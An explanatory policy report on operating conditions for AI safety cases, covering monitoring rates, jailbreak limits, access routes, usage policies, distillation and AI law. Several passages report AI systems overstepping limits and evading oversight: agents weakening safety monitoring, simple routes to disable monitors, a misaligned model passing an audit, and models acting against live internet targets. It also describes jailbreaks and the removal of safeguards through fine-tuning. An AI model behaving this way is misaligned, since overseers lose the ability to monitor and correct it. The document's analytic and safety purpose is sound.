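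A useful limit on monitoring would state a minimum sampling rate for each kind of traffic, because "monitoring is on" could describe very different levels of checking. In April, Anthropic had a monitor that read both prompts and responses. It sampled 25% of exchanges in which the model took actions through the most common agent software, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. If a model misbehaved in ten exchanges and the sampling was independent, this monitor would have a 94% chance of reading at least one of them at the higher rate and a 2% chance at the lower rate. A second monitor, which read only the model's responses, provided some extra coverage.

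The volume assumption is harder to turn into a limit. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer patches newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. During testing, it also patches after every three successful requests, so testers have to keep finding new jailbreaks. A real attacker could use the same jailbreak for a whole day. Clymer and colleagues treat this difference as harmless because their experts judge that novices can't benefit from more than three answers a day.

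Suppose an attacker needs 90 answers and takes two days to find each jailbreak. If each jailbreak yields three answers, finding the 30 needed takes 60 days, and using the answers at three a day takes another 30, or 90 days in total. If each jailbreak yielded 30 answers and the attacker could use 30 a day, three jailbreaks would be enough and the total would fall to nine days. The developer can't directly cap successful harmful requests, because it would have blocked any it recognised, but it could cap all requests on sensitive topics instead. A cap on each account does little if one person can open 50 accounts, so the volume limit also requires an identity check.

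The assumption that the weights will stay secure rests partly on a forecast of what states will do. Anthropic designed its protection to stop most non-state attackers. In June, it judged that a determined attempt by a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights, but it did not think such states were prioritising this. A developer can't make another government's priorities an operating condition, but it can limit how many employees are able to copy the weights and log every attempt to copy them.

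The assumption that staff will keep using a model in the same ways is easy to miss. To test its auditing methods, Anthropic deliberately trained a misaligned model, and the company's alignment assessment did not detect the problem. The model behaved badly in situations that could plausibly arise, but not when used in the ways Anthropic's staff were then using Mythos Preview. The same flaw would therefore cause no harm unless usage changed, for example with "the introduction of a new tool or scaffold" (software that lets the model take actions). The monitoring did catch the bad behaviour, but a developer could still add a condition that staff may not connect a new tool until auditors have repeated the tests with it.

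Such a condition requires someone to return to the safety case after release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases for rarely or insufficiently treating them as tools for a system's whole life. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for more reliance on staged deployment, live monitoring and "recurrent authorization", because the most concerning behaviour appeared only after staff had begun using the model. A simple version would be permission that expires every 90 days, since anyone could check whether it had lapsed.

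### Intent and identity

"No harmful use" is a poor operating condition because it describes people's intentions. A security engineer and a criminal may send a model identical requests to find flaws in the same program. It is also wrong as a prediction, since Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes people misusing Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026.

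"Only identity-verified accounts reach the unfiltered model" can be written as a limit because an inspector could check the accounts that received unfiltered answers against the list of verified accounts. A single unverified account among them is a breach, whatever its owner wanted. The developer still has to define the limit's terms, since "verified" could mean anything from a confirmed email address to a passport check.

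Identity is only a proxy for intent, so a safety case that relies on verifying users must also assume that verified people rarely misuse the model or lose control of their accounts. Verification can make misuse less likely and easier to trace, but it can't rule it out. The developer needs separate evidence of how often verified accounts are misused and how much damage one account could do.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

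Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 to a small group because of the model's hacking ability. *Project Glasswing* describes the programme, which lets organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. The launch partners included Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations received access. They could use the model through Anthropic's API or through cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

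On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, each of which had to meet the company's security requirements first. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also stated that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed. A week later, Anthropic judged its new safeguards strong enough and released Fable 5 to the public.

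Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. In Fable 5, classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). When they detect one in Anthropic's apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted, only to vetted partners, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page shows that it restricted Mythos 5.1 in the same way.

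Because access to the model was general, Anthropic had to consider two risks that it had left out of its risk assessment for Mythos Preview: that the model might undermine research at other AI developers, or that it might undermine decisions within major governments.

The table covers each release from assumption to response. "Documented" entries come from Anthropic's publications, and "illustrative" ones are invented examples of what a complete operating condition could contain.

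| Step | Mythos Preview, restricted release | Fable 5, general release |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Documented: the public has no access, so the April assessment can leave out risks from outside use | Documented: safeguards keep the model's most dangerous cyber and biological abilities from general users |
| Condition | Documented: only selected organisations have access, and those added in June must first meet security requirements | Documented: when a classifier detects a restricted topic, Fable 5 does not answer |
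| Surrogate | Illustrative: an approved account stands in for a trustworthy user | Documented: the content of a request stands in for the user's intent |
| Check | Illustrative: each day, staff compare the accounts active on all four routes with the approved list | Documented: outside testers and a bug bounty look for jailbreaks, and Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days. Illustrative: staff send known harmful requests through every route each hour |
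| Action on breach | Illustrative: staff suspend the account within an hour, review its requests and notify an outside inspector | Documented: Anthropic retrains the classifier. Illustrative: staff close any route where a test request gets through |

The restricted release is easier to check, but it limits which organisations have access, not which people within them use the model. If 200 organisations each gave 20 engineers access, 4,000 people could use the model. If one in 1,000 of them lost control of an account each year, four accounts would be lost annually, even though every organisation was on the approved list.

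For Fable 5, Anthropic allowed for errors in the surrogate much as nuclear engineers allow for errors in a thermometer. It set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful request would have to look very innocent to get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says it was much larger than in any earlier launch. This inconveniences users with legitimate requests, especially in security and biology.

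### A bypass and an order that Anthropic couldn't follow precisely

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order was clear, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it complied by suspending both models for everyone.

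The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow bypass should not be a reason to recall a model. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit.

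Much of the dispute arose because there was no agreed definition of a breach. If the condition was that nobody could ever bypass a classifier, Fable 5 breached it, and every other model would too, since Anthropic thinks perfect resistance is probably impossible. If the condition was that nobody could unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, the Amazon report did not show a breach.

Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes and how easily others could find it. Developers and regulators could agree in advance on what action each score requires. A jailbreak that gives even experts new abilities across several kinds of attack could require the developer to close the affected route within an hour, while one that enables nothing beyond what other public models already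 offer could allow 30 days for a repair. These times are illustrative, but agreeing on deadlines before launch would leave less to argue about afterwards.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. If it blocked exactly 99%, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, so suspending accounts after repeated attempts matters too. According to Anthropic, whatever gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

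Anthropic later loosened one of the limits. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how staff redrew the biology classifier's boundary to allow more harmless requests, consulted experts, and checked that the new version still generally caught harmful ones. A change like this alters the operating condition even though its wording, "the classifier is on", stays the same. The condition should therefore name the classifier's version and the tests it has passed.

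### Open-ended use

A car's operating domain can list roads, speeds and weather, but Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario individually for a model that people can use for anything. A ban on one use, such as medical diagnosis, is also hard to apply when someone describes a rash and asks what it might be. Developers can more easily limit access, such as which accounts can reach the model and which systems it can control. A rule against connecting the model to a hospital's patient records covers only part of medical diagnosis, but an engineer can check whether it is being followed.

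These limits won't prevent harmful uses that need no special access or tools. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers may have to write safety cases for specific applications rather than for a general release. This would make the assumptions easier to test but would also delay or exclude useful applications that nobody had thought to include.

An AI model can also break an assumption about its own deployment by changing how it is monitored, which a reactor can't do. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had described agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. A condition that monitoring is on therefore needs a second condition that the model has no permission to change the monitoring. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that its own system offered some simple ways to disable monitoring. It thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to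 exploit them competently without being told about them, so part of its confidence in the monitoring depended on a judgement about the model being monitored.

### Safeguards that differ by access route

People use the same model through apps, APIs, cloud services and internal tools, and its safeguards may work differently in each. Opus 4.8 takes over restricted requests from Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, but the standard API blocks them unless the customer has arranged a replacement. The condition "Opus 4.8 answers restricted requests" would therefore be false for many API customers, while "Fable 5 does not answer restricted requests" could apply to both the apps and the API.

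Differences between the app and the API can also make test results hard to interpret. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot 100 questions about how to vote, half through the app and half through the API, and 20 of the answers are wrong. If a safeguard that checks election answers runs only in the app, 2 of the errors might come from the app and 18 from the API. The error rate would then be 4% in the app and 36% through the API, and the overall rate of 20% would describe neither. A condition that limits wrong answers to 5% therefore has to specify the route.

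Sometimes a safeguard is missing from a route altogether. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges there. Even repeated testing of the public app would not have revealed the problem.

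Safety testing can also lead to harm, and testers may remove safeguards on purpose. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes a challenge that the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 times in July on several models with internet access. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets on the live internet. Mythos 5, with its normal safeguards removed, took 17 of them. The safeguards for public use were irrelevant to this test, which needed its own condition, such as a network that could reach only simulated targets.

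### A safety case for each route

The best response to these differences is to write a safety case for each access route instead of one for the whole model. Anthropic's separate treatment of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a partial step towards this. The conditions below are illustrative.

| Route | Condition that matters most | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Public apps | The current classifiers screen every request | Counts of requests received and screened |
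| API and cloud services | The same screening applies, and customers can't switch it off | The same counts from each provider, plus test requests |
| Vetted partners | Only approved accounts can use the model without the cyber safeguards | A daily comparison of active and approved accounts |
| Developer's own staff | The model can't change access controls or monitoring | Permission records and attempted changes |
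| Contractors | The classifiers for public users also run here | Test requests sent through the contractors' platform |
| Safety testers | The model can reach only simulated targets | Network logs |

Each case can then rely on narrower assumptions. A breach on the contractors' platform would require the developer to close or repair that platform, while people could keep using the public app. This also makes open-ended use easier to manage, because the developer can restrict the most dangerous abilities to routes with fewer users and stronger checks.

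However, the routes are not fully independent. They share the same weights, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without using any of the routes. A jailbreak found in the public app may also work through the API if both use the same classifier. The developer therefore needs a common safety case for the weights and shared safeguards, with conditions that each route's case has to meet. Railways do something similar when the safety case for a particular line has to meet conditions from the safety case for a signalling module.

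The list of routes also has to be complete. A developer could check this by comparing the total output of its servers with the logs from every known route. If the servers produced 10 billion words in a day and the logs accounted for only 9.8 billion, staff would need to find out where the other 200 million went. The gap might come from a logging error or from a route that has no safety case.

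## Usage policies and contracts as operating conditions for AI

A developer can meet some operating conditions through controls on its own servers, for example by screening every request. Others depend on what customers do with the model's answers, such as whether a doctor checks a diagnosis before the patient sees it. Developers put these in usage policies, their published rules on what people may use a model for, and make the policies part of their contracts.

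### What the policies prohibit and require

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the *Anthropic API Usage Policy* page on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. The policy prohibits some uses for everyone, including developing weapons, breaking into computers without the owner's permission and tracking people without their consent.

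Other uses are allowed under conditions. In 11 areas, including medicine, credit and employment, a qualified person must review the model's recommendation before anyone relies on it, and the person affected must know that AI helped to produce it. Where the law permits, some decisions wholly in the person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, don't need the review.

The rules for machinery come closest to nuclear practice. If Claude controls equipment that could hurt someone, a qualified person must always have a way to halt it. If the connection to Anthropic drops, the machine has to come to rest or stay in a safe condition. The equipment or a separate controller must enforce any limits on speed, force or temperature, so a robot arm limited to one metre a second stays within that limit even if Claude tells it to move at three.

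OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, also require human review of high-stakes actions and OpenAI's approval for national security or police work. OpenAI can grant exceptions that, much like a permit, cover only a named partner, use and set of conditions. It used to check far more uses in advance. Until late October 2022, companies building on its models had to wait for OpenAI to approve their applications. About two weeks after ending that requirement, OpenAI also stopped requiring them to register and relied on monitoring instead.

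Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter. It prohibits automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in areas such as housing and healthcare, unless a human supervises them. Google may make exceptions where it judges that substantial public benefits outweigh the harms.

Few of these rules would pass ONR's tests for a sound operating rule. Anthropic requires reviewers to "meaningfully review" a recommendation, but an inspector could check a doctor's signature more easily than whether she had thought about the recommendation. A doctor who approved 400 diagnoses in an eight-hour day would have averaged 72 seconds on each. A minimum review time would be a usable proxy for meaningful review, though a doctor could meet it by leaving the page open.

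### How the terms reach users

Suppose a hospital buys a symptom checker from a software company that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service. The terms have to pass from Anthropic to Amazon, then to the software company, the hospital and its patients.

Anthropic's policy is meant to cover everyone in the chain, including cloud customers and the end users of other companies' products. People who use Claude directly also agree to Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), a contract that includes the policy. The patients in this example may never have seen either document, so the software company and the hospital have to make sure the symptom checker complies.

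Cloud sellers help pass the terms on to their customers. Databricks, which sells access to several developers' models, reproduces OpenAI's *Usage policies* in its documentation. A company needs OpenAI's approval to run a service that gives others direct access to OpenAI's models, but not to run an ordinary application that uses a model for some of its features.

When the terms change, Anthropic emails its customers and depends on them to tell the next company in the chain. The usage policies don't require a record like the Danish railway's written acceptance of Siemens' conditions, so a software company can launch a symptom checker without telling Anthropic which doctor will review the answers.

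### Compared with a licence condition

| | Technical specification for a US reactor | AI usage policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | The company drafted it and the NRC approved it | The developer |
| Does it trace to a safety case? | Yes, the rule requires this | The policies cite no safety case, though some terms have a stated safety reason |
| Who checks? | The company, with NRC inspectors checking its work | The developer, for what it can see, and the deployer for the rest |
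| What does a breach cost? | A shutdown, a fine or the licence | A warning, slower service or loss of access, and possibly a lawsuit |
| Who may change it? | The company, with the NRC's approval | The developer |

Anthropic's usage policy binds a hospital or software company that uses its models, because Anthropic can cut off their access. This makes the policy stronger than a drug label, which leaves doctors free to prescribe off-label. But the policy does not bind Anthropic itself, which can waive or rewrite the rules.

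Newman and Sawicki (2026) warn in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* that AI suppliers can change their terms unilaterally at any time, and so settle disputed public questions in fine print. Outsiders can see the published wording, and ConductAtlas has stored five versions of Anthropic's policy. But a new version doesn't show whether anyone has checked the change against a safety case.

OpenAI says it prohibits customers from using its models to train substitutes because this can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. A safety case could include the corresponding assumption that the dangerous capabilities exist only behind the developer's classifiers.

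The developer can check compliance with only part of its usage policy. Anthropic can see a request to interpret a blood test, but not whether a doctor reads the answer before the patient does. Nor can it see whether a robot arm has an emergency stop. For these conditions, the deployer is both the duty holder and the only party that regularly checks compliance.

### Would a court enforce the terms?

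The legal force of these policies is uncertain. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that US courts may refuse to enforce many of them. They go through the claims a developer could bring and find a weakness in each. When they wrote, they knew of no developer that had sued a user for damages or sought a court order over a breach.

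A software company can often sue a customer who breaks its licence for copyright infringement, because copying the program without a licence is illegal. To do this, the company must own the copyright. The US Copyright Office does not register text or images that a machine produced without enough human creativity, and AI developers generally give users whatever rights exist in the outputs.

Henderson and Lemley think the weights probably have no copyright either, because an automated process sets the numbers and the law does not protect purely functional things. Courts do protect compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers that people can't read, but Henderson and Lemley argue that compiled software is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody writes the weights.

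The developer can turn to contract law instead. Most US courts accept that people agree to a website's terms if the notice is clear enough. But federal copyright law can override, or "preempt", a contract claim that would give a company the same control as a copyright. In 2022, a federal appeals court applied this rule to Genius, a website that accused Google of breaking its terms by copying song lyrics that Genius did not own. A developer that tries to stop people from copying outputs it doesn't own is in a similar position.

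Courts disagree about when copyright law preempts contract claims. An influential 1996 appeals decision, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, enforced a software licence that restricted the use of uncopyrightable data, and several other appeals courts take the same approach. More recently, Reddit accused Anthropic of taking its users' posts without permission. Its allegations went beyond copying to include bypassing technical safeguards and breaking access restrictions. A federal judge in California found that copyright law did not preempt Reddit's claims, according to Mondaq's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted*. The ruling went against Anthropic and sent the case back to a state court, but the same reasoning could help Anthropic against people who copy Claude.

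Whether a term is enforceable also depends on its type. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building a competing model to be the hardest to enforce, since these restrict copying and may also break competition law. They see some hypocrisy in developers training on the public's data while forbidding others to train on theirs. McCabe (2026) similarly argues in *Shadow Derivatives* that AI contracts recreate the effects of intellectual property without meeting its legal tests. Bans on impersonating people or writing malicious code are more likely to be enforceable because they protect something other than the right to copy. Most terms that matter to a safety case are of this kind.

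Even a valid contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a user posts a million of Claude's answers online and another company trains on them, that company may never have accepted Anthropic's terms. Anthropic might have a claim against the user, but the user may have little money, and the loss would be hard to calculate. *Putting GenAI on Notice*, which concerns websites trying to keep out AI developers' bots, argues for a broader view of who has agreed. It proposes that a bot's owner has notice of a site's terms once the bot has copied the page containing them. This might help a developer against a bot on its own website, but not against someone who downloads the answers elsewhere.

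Finally, a developer could invoke laws against hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person with lawful access to a computer system does not commit hacking merely by using it in a forbidden way. Henderson and Lemley therefore doubt that using prompts to bypass a model's safeguards counts as hacking, but they think a claim is stronger if someone gets around a login. *License to Distill*, published by the investment firm Variant, treats users as unauthorised if a developer has explicitly banned them. Banning an account may thus improve the developer's legal position if the same person returns under a false name.

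Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to prohibit harmful uses directly, but they accept that a developer running a model on its own servers can close an account without going to court. For a safety case, the ability to close accounts matters more than the ability to sue. If the case assumes that nobody uses the model to write malicious code and someone does, a judgment two years later may compensate the developer, but the assumption was still false when the attack happened.

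### What account bans can show

All three developers look for breaches themselves. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes automated systems, backed by manual checks, that scan use of the Gemini API. According to Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page about enforcement, the company notifies people of confirmed violations, may restrict their accounts after repeated ones, and hears appeals.

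Developers need human review because even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when breaches are rare. Suppose 10,000 of a developer's 10 million accounts break a rule. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others would flag 9,000 accounts that broke the rule and about 50,000 that didn't. Banning every flagged account would mostly punish innocent users.

Published cases show that developers find breaches and act on them. In January 2024, OpenAI banned a company that had used its model to imitate Dean Phillips, a candidate for US president. Threat reports such as Anthropic's also help other companies recognise the same methods of misuse.

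Ban counts can't measure how much misuse the developer missed. If a developer reports 12,000 bans and its systems catch 60% of offending accounts, 20,000 accounts broke the rules. If they catch 20%, 60,000 did. A rise in bans could mean more misuse or better detection. The number of banned accounts may also differ from the number of people banned, since someone who loses one account may open another.

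A developer could estimate the share of policy breaches it catches by having testers break the policy from accounts that its enforcement staff don't know about. If staff find 120 of 200 test accounts, the detection rate is 60% for that kind of breach. Real offenders may hide better than testers, so this estimate is probably too high, but it would still be more useful in a safety case than the number of bans.

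Some rules are not enforced at all. In 2024, Henderson and Lemley found that models answered requests for medical, legal and financial advice even though usage policies restricted it. The number of users banned for breaking such a rule would be close to zero however many users complied.

### The dispute over distillation

Developers often distill their own models, training a smaller model on a larger one's answers to cut running costs. Anthropic prohibits others from distilling Claude without permission, and in 2026 it accused several Chinese companies of doing so on a huge scale.

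In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Rowe, 2026, *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*). In June, it told US senators in a letter that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In the letter, which Reuters saw, Anthropic called this the largest known attack of its kind against it (AsiaOne, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

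The June figures average about 1,160 exchanges per account, or 19 a day over two months, which a busy programmer could easily match. A limit on each account would therefore have done little, and Anthropic had to find the link between accounts that may have looked ordinary individually.

ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarises a larger figure reported by September: 151 million exchanges in one Alibaba operation, which may include some of those in the June letter. The methods included using stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys, and buying users' transcripts from resellers. A stolen key makes the distiller look like an approved customer. A company that buys transcripts may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms, which is the gap in contract law that Henderson and Lemley had described.

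The Chinese response is that distillation is normal and the accusation is about competition. Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, a report in the state-run Global Times. Tian called distillation a widely adopted way to compress models and described the allegations as an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, Reuters (November 2026) reported that Chinese officials, in talks that July, had also defended distillation as a standard technique.

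Tian is right that distillation is common, and the complaint about competition has some force given how US developers collected their own training data, but neither point rebuts the charge about fake accounts and stolen cards. The figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the dispute. Three US security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in September (The Next Web, September 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*), though the US government isn't neutral either.

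A safety case might assume that nobody trains on Claude's answers because the policy forbids it. Whoever is right in this argument, that assumption would be false if even a small part of these figures were accurate. Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaigns, but it could not take back the answers it had already sent.

A rule can work better when the company that has to follow it adopts it internally. According to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, TikTok's owner ByteDance reportedly barred its own researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result. As of August 2026, Anthropic had not accused ByteDance of distilling its models. This is weak evidence because it comes from one company, and ByteDance could lift the ban because it was voluntary.

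### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Users with fake accounts break terms in secret, but the US Department of Defense openly objected to two of Anthropic's terms and had enough power to hurt the company for refusing to change them.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government would not accept any restrictions, and Anthropic would not drop these two. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk on 27 February 2026 (ConductAtlas, *Change record*, 2026). The designation can restrict federal purchases of Anthropic's products and also affects defence contractors.

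There were two designations under different laws, and the courts have disagreed about them:

- By April, a federal court in northern California had issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order in Anthropic's favour. Security Boulevard's *AI Governance by Terms of Service is Not Governance at All* (2026) describes the court as sceptical of the government's use of the supply-chain label.
- In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.
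- On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.
- On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

Anthropic requested a rehearing of the appeals ruling, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

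The government has a reasonable concern about depending on a supplier that can change how a model behaves. An army that plans an operation around Claude needs to know that Anthropic won't alter or withdraw it halfway through. One can also argue on democratic grounds that elected officials and the law, rather than a company's terms of service, should govern how the military fights.

In Anthropic's favor, a company can normally refuse to sell its product for a particular use, and the government could have bought a different model. A supply-chain designation is meant to protect the government from unsafe suppliers. The finding of retaliation matters because using the designation to punish a company for its position on surveillance would discourage other suppliers from setting limits.

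In both arguments, the terms are a real constraint, but the dispute shows how weak a term can be against a powerful customer. In nuclear power, the regulator is stronger than the company it regulates. Here the developer tried to enforce a limit on its own government and was itself penalized. A safety case that assumes no customer will use a model for mass surveillance therefore has to examine the contracts with the customers most able to demand an exception.

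AI developers' contracts with government customers may differ from their public usage policies. Anthropic can tailor restrictions for some government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. OpenAI requires approved national security customers to preserve human judgement over the use of force and to follow its restrictions on domestic mass surveillance. In both cases, outsiders can read the general rule but may not know what a particular agency has agreed to.

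### When the developer releases the weights

Some developers let anyone download a model's weights under a licence that restricts how the model is used. The OpenRAIL family of licences prohibits using a model to give medical advice. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers both Google's health models and models that people make from them, and forbids users to let others break the rules.

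These terms can look much like those for a hosted model, which runs on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control. But once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can't monitor their use or take them back. Meta sent takedown notices when people first shared copies of its Llama model without permission, then gave up as the copies spread. People also repost models with the licence changed or missing, so the next user may not know about the restrictions.

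Users with access to a model's weights can disable its built-in safeguards. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which removing just 3% of a model's weights disabled its refusals. The Llama 3.2 licence forbids users to remove the model's safety measures, but this may deter honest researchers more than criminals. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites where people used open image models to make sexual images of real people without consent. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued under its own licence.

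A licence still has some effect, since a hospital with lawyers will probably obey it even if a court might not enforce it. But the people most likely to cause serious harm are the least likely to comply, and nobody can measure how many do.

A safety case for released weights should therefore not rely on the licence. In the formula for broken assumptions, this means setting P(A fails) to 1, so the risk of harm is P(harm | A fails). If the licence forbids using the model to design a pathogen, the developer has to show that the risk is acceptable even when someone ignores the licence, removes the safeguards and trains the model further. It might show that the model lacks the necessary knowledge and that a small group couldn't add it cheaply.

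### What a hosted model allows

The developer of a hosted model can route every request through a checkpoint and block a request before the model answers. The developer can also slow down or close an account, and can change a safeguard for every user on the same day. Making the same change to downloaded copies would take months or never happen.

A developer can replace some usage policy terms with technical controls. Anthropic's policy allows people to look for security flaws in systems they own or have permission to test. A classifier can't tell who owns a system, so Anthropic blocks some of these requests by default and lets security workers apply for adjusted access through its Cyber Verification Program. The safety case then has to assume that the checks on applicants work, which an auditor can test, rather than that everyone reads the policy.

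Constant monitoring puts confidential information at risk, because requests can contain medical records or trade secrets. It also covers only what happens on the developer's servers. The model may give a doctor and a patient the same answer, and only the hospital knows whether a doctor saw it before the patient did.

Hosting also protects a model's safeguards only as far as the developer controls the model. Henderson and Lemley describe research in which researchers removed the safeguards from a version of ChatGPT with less than a dollar's worth of extra training through OpenAI's customisation service. A developer that offers such a service can still screen the customised model's answers or switch the service off.

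## Laws that could make AI deployment conditions enforceable

A developer that drops a rule from its usage policy, or switches off a classifier that its safety case relies on, may not have to explain the change to anyone. Its contracts mainly bind its customers, and legislation is needed to bind the developer. The European Union has the most detailed law. California, New York and Illinois have passed shorter ones, which largely require developers to keep promises they write themselves.

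### The EU AI Act and narrow systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people for credit. Under the Act, the company that supplies a system is the provider and the organisation that uses it is the deployer.

Suppose a Dutch software company sells a tool that ranks applications for warehouse jobs. Its assumptions reach employers in four steps:

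1. The provider defines the intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use. Here, the tool ranks applications written in Dutch, and a recruiter makes the decision.
2. The provider assesses the risks of that use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the purpose that could easily result from ordinary human behaviour. Someone may try the tool on applications in Polish, for example.
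3. Under Article 13, the provider writes instructions for use. These cover the purpose, the accuracy it measured, the circumstances that could create risks, and the human oversight the tool needs.
4. Under Article 26, the employer must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that its staff follow the instructions. If following them could itself create a risk, the employer must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

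This resembles aviation, where the manufacturer writes the flight manual and the law requires pilots to stay within its limits. A large employer that ignores the instructions could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

If the employer changes the tool's purpose, for example by adapting it to choose staff for redundancy, Article 25 can make the employer the provider. The employer then has to assess the risks of the new use, because the Dutch company never did.

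None of these duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July and postponed them. According to National Law Review, they will now apply to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit from 2 December 2027. They will apply to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities.

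### A chatbot with no particular purpose

The four steps depend on a purpose narrow enough to test, which a general-purpose model doesn't have. The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that such AI is more of a service and "does not fit the product mold".

Article 25 of the EU AI Act also applies to anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk. If a personnel manager pastes 60 job applications into an ordinary chatbot and asks for a ranking, then on a strict reading the manager's employer becomes a provider. It must then produce a full risk assessment and technical documentation for a system whose training data it has never seen. Lawyers could dispute whether such brief use changes the system's purpose, but the employer is unlikely to have considered the question.

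The developer would normally have to help the new provider by giving it information, unless the developer has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a ban in the developer's terms can therefore leave the employer with the legal responsibility while doing little to stop the ranking. If a safety case assumes that nobody uses the chatbot to choose staff, the ban makes that assumption only slightly more likely to be true.

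### What a developer must tell the companies that build on its model

Separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires the developer to give information to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own systems. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, part of a voluntary code, explains how to comply. The information includes the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, its acceptable use policy and the technical requirements for integrating it. Developers that sign the code must supply this information within 14 days of a request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

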